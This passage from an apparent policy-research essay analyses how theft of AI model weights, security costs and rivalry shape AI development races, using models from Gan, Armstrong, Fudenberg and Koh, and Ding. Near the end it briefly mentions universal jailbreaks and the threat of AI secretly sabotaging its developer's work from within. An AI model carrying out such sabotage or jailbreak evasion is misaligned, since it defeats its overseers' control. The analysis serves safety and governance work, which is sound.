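| 0.1 | 6.7% | 42% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 7% | 43% |

A prize one-tenth the size leads to almost the same risk if decisiveness is ten times as high. At a decisiveness of 300, a player that is 1 per cent stronger than its rival has odds of about 20 to 1 of winning. At that level, two players accept a 43 per cent chance of catastrophe for a prize worth a hundredth of what they would lose in the catastrophe. Polborn proved that for any prize, however small, there is a level of decisiveness at which everyone drops all restrictions.

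The theft model behaves similarly. A fixed loss of 10 points brings three developers to complete security in the base case, but the same loss leaves them with no security if decisiveness doubles.

Gan tested the link between speed and the prize by removing it. In this version, the prize is just as large but goes to one of the three developers by lottery. The developers put only 0.33 per cent of their computing power into making AI more capable, down from 50 per cent. The takeoff period lasts 55 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent.

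How much danger the contest causes depends on what else is in the model. Developers also race because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If Gan first makes each developer count all of the danger it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent with the contest still running. Removing the contest as well then lowers it to 6 per cent. Removing the contest cuts the risk by 63 percentage points if it is done first but only 27 if it is done second, because each cause multiplies the effect of the other. If the original risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for less than half of the avoidable risk, averaged over the two orders.

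The size of the prize matters in Gan's model because each developer also has a business that it keeps if it loses the race, but not if there is a catastrophe. In the original version, the prize is worth three times as much as that business, and the risk is 75 per cent. The risk falls to 49 per cent if the two are worth the same, and rises to 81 per cent if the prize is worth nine times as much. Like the fixed loss in the theft model, the business gives a developer something to protect whether or not it wins.

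### Bigger prizes attract thieves

The theft model treats the attackers as given, but a thief also wants the prize. In the model of Chen and colleagues, firm B decides at the start how much to spend on getting a spy into firm A. A doesn't know whether there is a spy or whether the breakthrough is possible. A keeps looking for the breakthrough until it becomes too pessimistic to go on.

A larger reward always makes B spy more. It also gives A more to gain from a breakthrough, but B's extra spying makes A more likely to have to share the benefit. The second effect can outweigh the first. In one example, raising the reward from 1.9 to 2.3 raises the chance of a successful infiltration from about 31 to 90 per cent. A then gives up slightly sooner, when it thinks the chance that the breakthrough is possible has fallen to 39 per cent rather than 37 per cent.

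A bigger prize could make AI models more likely to be stolen even if developers protected them just as well, because more people would try harder to steal them. In Chen and colleagues' model, A can't buy better security, so the model can't show whether security would improve enough to offset the thief's extra effort.

In the model, the kind of thief matters. An independent hacker who steals the breakthrough can sell it to B or take money from A to keep quiet. If the two firms are equally fast and the future is discounted as in the example above, the secret is worth twice as much to B as the hacker's silence is to A. B can then outbid A by paying slightly more than half of what the secret is worth to B. Because the hacker expects to gain less from a theft than B would, the hacker puts less effort into it, and A does more research than it would if B spied directly. A state that hands stolen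 weights to its own companies is more like B than like the hacker.

### Could better security speed up the race?

Security also changes how much winning is worth. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, it will soon have the technology too, and the winner's lead won't last. Protecting the weights makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so it may give every developer a stronger reason to hurry. In the theft model's base case, a win is worth 62.5 points on average with the security the developers choose, and 100 points if theft is impossible.

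*Against racing to AGI* supports one step of this argument. It argues that losing would be much less frightening if AI did not let the winner dominate everyone else, because the losers might catch up in time. Theft is one way they could do so.

The accident model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how large the effect might be. Take two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with µ and enmity both equal to 1, so without a disaster the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Each team then chooses a precaution level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Suppose that after a safe victory the loser has an even chance of stealing the AI, and that a theft leaves both teams with 0.5. The winner of a safe race then expects 0.75 and the loser 0.25.

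With precaution s, winning is now worth only 0.5s more than losing, so a team that cuts precaution by ε gains 0.5sε and loses 0.5 × 0.75ε through extra disasters. The gain and loss are equal when s is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Perfect security would raise that chance to 50 per cent.

This calculation favours theft because it assumes that the stolen copy never causes a disaster. In practice, a thief may remove the safeguards or run the copy carelessly. If a stolen copy destroys everything more than about 44 per cent of the time, the possibility of theft makes the world less safe in this example, even after allowing for the slower race. The possibility of theft also slows the race only if the losing team can steal the weights itself, since theft by a criminal gang does not make defeat less painful for that team. The theft must also come early enough, because a copy is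 of little use to the loser once the winner has turned its lead into lasting control.

Economists who model espionage have reached different conclusions about whether security increases competitors' effort. In Chen and colleagues' numerical example, with a reward of 2.3, firm A continues its research until its belief in the breakthrough falls to 27 per cent if B cannot spy, compared with 39 per cent if B can. Better protection therefore leads to more research in this model, which is welcome for an ordinary product but could speed up the race for a dangerous one. However, Grabiszewski and Minor (2019), in *Economic Espionage*, found that stronger measures against spies can also reduce a country's research and increase foreign theft. Stupak, in *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races*, modelled competitors that can spy on each other and found that the effect on their total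 investment could be positive or negative.

### Smaller leads and more hostile rivals

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the spies in the Manhattan Project, argues that the history of the atomic bomb suggests espionage makes a race more dangerous. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of an American one. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies. Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were spies.

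Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved much time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. But the scientists gained confidence in the design, because two spies had delivered it independently and it was therefore unlikely to be an American trick. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to it in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to keep the Americans out. The exposure of the spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may also have made it harder to place nuclear weapons under international control.

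In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this history suggests that the leader would take less precaution. Suppose capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. The leader takes precaution of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If spies halve the lead and their discovery raises enmity to 1, precaution falls to 0.2. For this reason, the essay recommends that even people who don't mind which side wins should oppose espionage.

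It also considers Stafford and colleagues' finding that a narrower gap can be safer when enmity is high, but argues that the extra hostility would outweigh this benefit. One reader objected that even allies spy on each other all the time, so another spy adds little to the hostility between states that already fear each other. The author replied that governments expect most spying but react strongly to an unexpected spy in a sensitive post.

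The argument that security intensifies the race is about theft after the race. Teams hurry less if they expect such a theft to shrink the prize. The argument from nuclear history is about theft during the race, which shrinks the lead that lets the front team be careful. Research secrets are more likely to leak during the race, and finished weights can leak only at the end of it, so guarding the secrets may calm a race more than guarding the weights. The line between during and after the race is less clear with AI, because developers use each finished model to help build the next.

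Failed spying may be the worst case, since it causes hostility without making the prize any smaller. In the example with two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, if enmity is 0.8 without spying, each team takes a precaution level of 0.625. If spying raises enmity to 1 but never succeeds, precaution falls to 0.5. The loser would have to steal the winner's AI a third of the time before the teams were as careful as they were without spying. A developer with moderately good security could therefore face both a hostile rival and a prize that is still worth racing for.

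Theft may help a follower keep up but not take the lead. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson found that East Germany's productivity would have fallen further behind West Germany's without industrial espionage, according to a summary by ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank. But Meyersson also found that espionage reduced the country's own research. In an article carried by OODA Loop, he described it as a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader". East Germany copied an IBM mainframe computer in the 1960s but ran into trouble when it tried to make an advanced memory chip. If AI is similar, theft will tend to keep a follower close behind the leader without letting it pass, and the leader will remain under pressure.

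The nuclear and East German cases are about how much time and money spying saved. They provide little evidence on whether the side that lost its secrets then became less careful about accidents, which is the step that matters most to the argument.

### If nobody kept secrets

If theft shrinks the prize, the extreme case is a race in which every discovery reaches every competitor at once. Gan modelled this case with developers that publish all their findings immediately. None of them can get ahead, so each has the same chance of winning whatever it does. Each developer also takes into account all of the danger its research creates, rather than a third of it, because that research moves all the others forward. With both reasons to race gone, a developer accepts a month's delay if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent in the race. Together, the three developers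 put an average of 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the period lengthens to 69 months, the same as under a common rule.

Real publication would fall short of this. A developer could release its findings six months late, which would give it a six-month head start, and it could also keep some of its research private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use published findings without publishing their own.

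The leader also has the least reason to publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers that care about their distance from the best competitor. Publishing brings a developer some help from outside programmers, but it also helps its rivals. For example, a leader at 10 might have two followers at 6 and 5. If the leader publishes, it gains 1 and the followers gain 3 each, so its lead shrinks from 4 to 2. If the developer at 6 publishes, it gains 1 while the leader, which has less to learn, gains 0.5, so the gap narrows from 4 to 3.5. The other follower gains 3 and overtakes the publisher, 8 to 7, but this doesn't matter to a developer that measures itself only against the leader. This fits the present pattern: the strongest models are closed, and the best models with published weights trail them by some months.

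A theft by one outsider is very different from publication because only the thief learns the secrets. The victim's other rivals can still fall behind one another, so they have nearly as much reason to race as before. The thief also publishes nothing in return and can add its own discoveries to the stolen ones.

Suppose an outsider takes half of the prize from whichever of the three developers wins, and leaves the rest of their business alone. By Gan's formula, the reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay then falls from 8.3 to about 5.8 per cent. This eases the pressure to race, but far less than full publication, which lowers the figure to 0.25 per cent. The formula also leaves out the danger from the thief, which now has an advanced AI model of its own.

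## Does one developer's extra security lead its rivals to follow?

When one developer slows down to protect its model weights, its rivals become more likely to win the race. They may respond by improving their own security, because a delay is now less likely to make them lose. Or they may cut their security to move faster and increase their advantage.

### When rivals follow in the theft model

Suppose several equal developers are in equilibrium and one of them, A, adds a little security. The chance of winning, p, then rises for a rival, B. B's best level of security still satisfies the earlier formula:

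1 − θ(1 − z) = θ/(a(1 − p)) + D/(ap(1 − p)R).

The left-hand side rises with B's security, z, so B adds security if the right-hand side rises with p. The first term on the right does rise, because slowing down reduces B's chance of winning by a smaller proportion when p is higher. The second term, which comes from the fixed loss D, falls as long as p is below one half, because a higher p gives B more to lose by slowing down but doesn't increase D.

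As p rises, the first term grows at the rate θ/(a(1 − p)²) and the second shrinks at the rate D(1 − 2p)/(aRp²(1 − p)²). The growth is larger if

θR/D > (1 − 2p)/p².

With n equal developers, p is 1/n and the right-hand side becomes n(n − 2). So rivals follow A if θR, the part of the reward that the winner loses in a theft, is more than n(n − 2) times D.

If the reward is 100 points, a theft takes half of it and D is 5, then θR/D is 10. The threshold n(n − 2) is 3 for three developers, 8 for four and 15 for five, so three or four developers follow one another and five do not. This matches the earlier result that, with these values, security is lowest at a 23 per cent chance of winning. Four equal developers each have a 25 per cent chance, so a rise in that chance makes a developer more careful, whereas with five the chance is 20 per cent and a small rise makes a developer less careful.

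The condition describes small changes. The next table shows what happens if A moves to complete security and the others then choose their best response.

| Developers | Security of each before | Rivals' security after | Chance of at least one theft before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 76% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 90% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 94% | 91% |

The rivals barely react in any of these cases. With three developers, the chance of a theft would have fallen to 61 per cent even if the rivals had not reacted.

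A's expected score also depends on whether its rivals can see the change. With three developers, A expects 25.2 points before it adds security. Afterwards it expects 25.5 if the others see the change and respond, but only 24.2 if they don't know about it and stay where they were. A developer can therefore gain by openly committing to strong security if its rivals follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that ways of making binding commitments can improve welfare in some circumstances. But with five developers, A loses by adopting complete security whether or not the others see it.

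A fine for every theft raises D, which makes all developers more careful but less inclined to follow a careful rival.

### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

Gan found a condition of the same form for developers that choose how fast to advance. When one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the business that each developer keeps even if it loses, which corresponds to D.

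Gan's main case, with three developers and a prize worth three times the business, is exactly on the boundary. The rivals ignore a very small slowdown but respond to a large one. In the table, one developer limits the share of its computing power it uses to make AI more capable, and the other two choose their shares freely. Without a limit, all three choose 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

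| Restrained developer's share | Rivals' share | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk if all three keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If only one of the three developers restrains itself, this achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three, because the other two are still racing each other. Similarly, in the theft model with three developers and a D of 5, complete security at one developer achieves about 30 per cent of the reduction in the chance of at least one theft that complete security at all three would achieve.

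A rule that applies to all developers can also lose part of its effect if it covers precautions but not speed. Gan raised the share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent at all three developers. They responded by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which left nothing for customers. The risk fell from 75 to 54 per cent. With a common limit on speed as well, it would have fallen to 4 per cent.

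The first of these results probably exaggerates the response, because Gan's developers lose no revenue when they stop serving customers. Another of Gan's calculations shows a smaller response. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and developers kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the reduction. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

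A rule on security would slow every developer directly, so none would fall behind by obeying it. But developers could try to recover the lost time by cutting a precaution that the rule doesn't cover, such as safety testing.

### Stopping first

Rivals may also follow one another because they fear the same disaster. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with these remarks and examines when two firms would stop voluntarily.

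In the model, each of two firms improves its technology at a constant speed until it stops permanently. While either is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built. A firm's profits rise with the quality of its own technology and fall with the quality of its rival's.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

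If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime and is still exposed to a disaster. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, although both firms would do better if they both stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, this happens only if the news takes on average more than 15 times as long to arrive as a disaster takes to strike during a race.

Doubt about the rival does more damage than delay. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a reckless type that never stops, and that news of a stop takes on average twice as long to arrive as a disaster. With the values in the same example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is not reckless:

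- Below about 9 per cent, both firms race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, there is one equilibrium in which firms that are not reckless stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above 17 per cent, it can be worth stopping first. If the figure is 50 per cent, the chance that two firms of the sensible type race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

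These thresholds are low because a joint stop in the example is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. Where a joint stop brings a smaller gain, firms need more trust.

Faster news can even make restraint harder. If two firms plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to carry on until it sees the other stop, and quick news makes waiting less risky. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is not reckless. If news takes 2.5 times as long to arrive as a disaster, the firms can still stop together. If it takes the same time, they can't, because each would wait for the other. If it takes half the time, restraint becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response.

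### Slowing down to match safety

A developer can add or drop a security measure at any time, so a permanent stop is a poor comparison. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, offers a closer one because its two firms can change speed at any time.

Safety knowledge in this model improves at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. A "pacing" firm advances only as fast as safety knowledge does. A firm's profit grows at the rate α with its own progress and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

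Each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. If the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike firms that race ahead of safety, is below this difference, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because it loses the whole benefit of its own progress. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. If the hazard is between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

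For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one case with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to stop a leader from slowing down when it expects its rival to race whatever happens. Both firms would do better if they paced together, and they can sustain this if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks the pattern.

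The threat works less well when firms can hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a rival learns of a new AI model only when it is released, after a delay L, a firm that races in secret gains a lasting lead of (1 − g)L.

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh's formula can be applied with the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing lasts as long as the delay is no more than about 55 per cent of the average time to a disaster. At 0.6, the limit is only 5 per cent. At 1 or above, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before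 release.

### Security that rivals can't see

Security is harder to observe than capability. Rivals can test a model once it is for sale, but they can't test how well its developer guards the weights. A developer could drop a security measure for a year without its rivals knowing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 8 of 13 companies disclose the measures they use to prevent unauthorised copying or release of their main model's weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their public record, and the commitment to protect weights had the lowest average score, at 22.9 per cent. A company with strong security may still have a low score if it discloses little about it.

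Companies have good reason to keep some details of their security secret, since a full description would help attackers. But at least one company met each of the study's criteria for weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping attackers much. A rival that reads a list of security measures still can't tell whether they work or whether staff follow them.

The best evidence that people follow a careful rival comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which players could see each other's choices after every round and tended to follow the rival's last move. The researchers also simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. When strategies spread mostly through success rather than chance, always choosing unsafe development did best at a maximum setback risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start unsafe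 and then respond to the rival's last move. At 90 per cent, it was to start safe and then do the same. Responding this way is possible only when players can see the rival's choices.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, fear of a shared disaster keeps developers restrained. That fear is also a weaker motive for security, because a theft mostly hurts the developer that is robbed. If A neglects its security, B gains little by threatening to neglect its own.

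The exception is the earlier case of a thief who is content with either of two similar models. In that case, the result may be that both developers protect their weights or that neither does. This resembles the middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the outcome depends on expectations. An inspector who confirmed that both developers met a standard, without revealing how, could give each a reason to keep protecting its weights.

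### Do visible precautions alert rivals?

Rivals may also take a visible precaution as a sign that a developer has something worth guarding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises stronger protection for its weights "if and when we observe evidence that our models are proficient" at certain dangerous tasks. A rival that saw this developer tighten its security could conclude that the developer had built such a model, and might then hurry to catch up.

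*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies this problem for public warnings. A laboratory that finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning helps others defend themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. It contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress, but advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so a rival treats it as a sign of progress. The rival then decides whether to start its next research effort sooner. If it does, an advanced laboratory loses more than a less advanced one because its lead is more valuable.

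In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up is worthwhile for the rival if it is at least 60 per cent sure that a finding came from one. If every finding became public, the rival would always speed up. When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories publish 18 per cent of their findings and other laboratories publish 28 per cent. A warning is then exactly 60 per cent likely to come from an advanced laboratory, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. If the rival sped up after every warning, more of the advanced laboratories would stay silent, and warnings would no longer be worth acting on.

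Larger rewards for publishing warnings lead laboratories to publish more of them, but rivals also speed up after a larger share of those warnings. In the example, a large enough reward makes the rival speed up after every warning, and the warnings then raise the risk of an accident. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in Ding's model, because a laboratory publishes only if it expects to gain more from preventing accidents than it loses when its rival speeds up.

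Letting laboratories also report to defenders in private helps much more, even though private reports reach fewer defenders. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report then choose the private channel. Rivals speed up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Both kinds of laboratory also report more of their findings.

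Real cases are less clear. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it limited access to the model while others fixed them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity work. But that programme had existed since February, and Anthropic had published the model's test results along with the warning. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that news of progress can speed up a rival. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That case didn't involve a safety warning or a security measure.

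Ding's result applies only partly to security because, unlike a warning, a security measure can work without other people knowing about it. A developer that fears alerting its rivals can strengthen its security quietly, but it then gives up any chance that they will follow. Some measures are hard to hide, such as moving staff into a closed building or cutting off a data centre from the internet.

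The timing of a security upgrade affects how much rivals learn from it. If a company improves its security only after a test shows that a model has dangerous capabilities, rivals can infer the result from the upgrade. If it makes the same improvement on a date set a year in advance, or if all developers have to meet the same standard by that date, rivals learn almost nothing about its latest model.

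## How much speed does strong security cost a frontier developer?

The slowdown from complete security, a, is 1.2 in the theft model's base case. If each month of lead raises a developer's odds by about 8 per cent, as Gan assumed, this is a delay of 16 months. The table shows what equal developers choose when the delay is longer or shorter than this and the rest of the base case is unchanged.

| Delay caused by complete security | Two developers | Three developers | Five developers |
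|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 16 months | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 24 months | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Every developer chooses complete security if it delays them by six months, regardless of the number of rivals, but almost none do if the delay is two years. These thresholds also depend on how much the winner loses from a theft. If the winner loses a fifth of its reward instead of half, three developers choose complete security when the delay is four months or less, and none do when it is five months or more.

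A lasting slowdown adds up over a race. A company that works 10 per cent more slowly for 18 months, the length of Gan's takeoff period, falls 1.8 months behind, and one that works at half speed falls nine months behind.

### How each measure slows research

Limiting access to the weights could affect hundreds of employees. *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could interact with the weights in their daily research (Dean, 2025). If the company cut that number to thirty, many of the other 970 could manage with software that doesn't expose the weights. Researchers who study the model's internals would lose more, as would safety researchers, who often need to test the newest model in ways nobody planned for.

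Some companies also require several people to approve access. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists temporary access to weights as one of its controls. An employee gets this access only with a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Suppose an experiment takes eight hours and approval adds two. A researcher who can do nothing else in the meantime completes four experiments in 40 hours instead of five, but she loses much less time if she can run several at once.

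An isolated network makes it harder to bring in outside software. At the highest level, RAND would allow software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier, so engineers would have to rebuild or replace many everyday tools. RAND's 2026 report on research secrets also rules out AI coding assistants that run outside the network, starting at the fourth of its five levels. This rule is less of a burden for a frontier developer, which can run its own assistant inside the network, than for a company that rents one. It is less clear whether a developer could still sell access to its model. In the talk *Security*, SL5 Task Force co-leader Thiergart (2025) listed this among the open problems at SL5.

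Limits on data leaving the data centre exploit the size of the weights. To copy two terabytes in a month, a thief has to send about 0.8 megabytes per second without a break. A limit on outgoing data can make this very slow or easy to notice, but it also hinders experiments that produce large files, such as recordings of a model's internal activity. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would work very well with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. Anthropic has introduced limits of this kind and reports that setting them required it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which unexpectedly made attacks easier to detect.

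Dividing research into compartments leaves each researcher with fewer colleagues who can help. In a group of 100 researchers, 4,950 pairs can discuss their work. If the company splits them into five closed groups of 20, only 950 pairs can. Most of the lost conversations would have led nowhere, but nobody can tell in advance which ones matter. Under RAND's strictest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is especially hard in AI because researchers often combine ideas from different areas. Thiergart said that the extreme compartments typical of secret US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

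At first, vetting mostly delays hiring. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which employs many non-citizens. Brundage calls the cost of some extreme measures potentially infinite, because a company that excluded non-citizens could destroy the advantage it wanted to protect. The staff who remain also face stricter rules. At RAND's fourth level for research secrets, employees must report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and do any remote work from approved places. The fifth level bans remote work on the secrets and includes living quarters on site.

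Even harsh restrictions may leave a spy in place. Dean assumes that between 0.5 and 1 per cent of American staff with access to important secrets pass them to China. At 1 per cent, a group of 1,000 would contain about ten such people. A group of 100 would still have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, if each person's loyalty is independent of the others'. A company could therefore accept most of the slowdown and still fail to keep its secrets from a top state.

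### Estimates of the total slowdown

The available estimates of the total slowdown are judgements. For instance, the halved pace that Brundage called untenable is hypothetical. A developer three months ahead would lose its lead within six months if it worked at half its rival's speed. Brundage thinks most single measures would slow a developer far less than that, but that introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive. In his view, companies therefore add security bit by bit and do as much as they think they can manage, which is too little to stop the most capable states.

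Brundage nevertheless rejects what he calls "security doomerism", the belief that states will steal AI models whatever developers do, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He would give up on protecting most research secrets, which people can carry in their heads, and concentrate on the weights of the most capable models. He compares these weights with the private keys that secure internet commerce. Some of those keys would be worth billions to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe while people around the world rely on them daily. Brundage would require several people to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, restrict the kinds of data that can pass through its cables, and apply stricter rules to more sensitive models.

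The comparison is weaker for research than for serving customers, because researchers change a model constantly, while a key stays the same for years. Brundage's plan would probably slow a company only a little once a model is finished, and more during development.

Slower work by staff also slows AI progress by a smaller proportion, because progress depends on computing power too. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, estimates that making a company's staff ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold. If the same relationship holds for slowdowns, a 20 per cent loss of staff productivity slows progress by about 10 per cent, and a 50 per cent loss slows it by about 28 per cent. Over 18 months, these would be delays of 1.8 and 5.1 months. In the theft model, three developers would accept either delay if a theft took half of the winner's reward.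 If it took a fifth, they would accept only the shorter delay.

RAND's 2026 report describes the burden of protecting research secrets qualitatively: minimal at the first two security levels, noticeable at the third, and a fundamentally different way of operating at the top two. Twenty specialists rated attacks and defences for the report, but only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how well a measure works than how many experiments it would prevent. Even so, those who stressed the need for strong security generally didn't dispute that it would be burdensome.

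The most pessimistic estimate from inside a frontier company is in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 essay by the Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection against state-backed attackers. The author saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The author knows the company's systems well but was defending a decision to drop the requirement.

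Dean's forecast is more optimistic about time. He estimates that the leading American and Chinese projects would need about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5 in protecting their weights if their governments treated this as a top priority. He based some of his forecasts on anonymous polls of security professionals, who tended to think that level 5 would take more than six months even with that much help. Research can continue while a company builds these defences, but Dean gives no figure for how much slower it would be. In his scenario, AI does much of the research by then, so a company can cut the number of people with access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 to between 100 and 200 without losing as much as it would today.

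According to all these judgements, the first steps slow a developer only a little and the last ones slow it a great deal. The theft model assumes instead that each step reduces a developer's odds by the same share. If the slowdown grows steeply after level 3, rivals could all reach that level without losing much and then stop there, even if the number of competitors changed.

### Money and staff

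The head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, gave a talk in February 2024 called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thought level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he didn't have a well-calibrated estimate. If progress were proportional to spending, this would slow a company by a third. The true effect would probably be smaller, because some security costs are fixed and AI companies have grown enormously since the talk.

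The speaker worked on security at Anthropic in 2022, when two people did it part-time. By early 2024, the team had a few dozen members and planned to double. The team grew fast, but a dozen engineers can't replace a data centre's hardware or check every piece of software in it. RAND would also want the team to include people who can find unknown software flaws and have experience dealing with intelligence agencies.

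### What developers say they can withstand

Outside judgements of the leading companies' security have changed little in almost three years. The speaker from Palisade put most of the companies between levels 2 and 3 in 2024. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. The assessments that the Financial Times described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, roughly where Dean had expected leading American companies to be. Different people made these judgements with different information, so comparing them can't show exactly how much security improved. But the models became far more valuable over the same period, and security doesn't seem to have kept up.

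Anthropic's promises are the easiest to trace. In 2023, it publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause if the required measures weren't ready in time.

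Anthropic first faced a serious test of this commitment in May 2025, when it activated a set of protections called ASL-3. Its security measures were meant to stop most attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Previously, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone working under pressure from a state.

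Anthropic's exception to its security standard covers employees who can request access to systems that process model weights. AI Lab Watch thinks this is probably a large group, and presumes that Anthropic made the exception at the last minute because it couldn't meet the old standard. The blog also points out that an outsider can hack an employee's account, so a company that can't defend against its own staff is exposed to many other attackers.

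Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and explained it by pointing to the two dangers the standard was meant to address. The first was that many people with little training might use its models to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought theft was less likely to matter here than a universal jailbreak, a trick that repeatedly gets a model to ignore its safeguards. It also thought relatively few employees could steal a model. The second danger was AI secretly sabotaging the company's work from within, which generally doesn't require theft.

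*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives a third account, in which Anthropic's own staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a skilled engineer with authorised access must be unable to steal the weights, which the author considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read the standard less strictly, and the company probably met that reading even without its new limits on outgoing data. This supports the critics' suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the stricter reading, but it doesn't show that this was why the company changed the wording. The company's explanation also includes little about theft by a competitor, the danger that matters most in a race.

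### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with public goals and regular reports on risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 for AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

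Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. The first two in the table apply to models that cross the same threshold for automating research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
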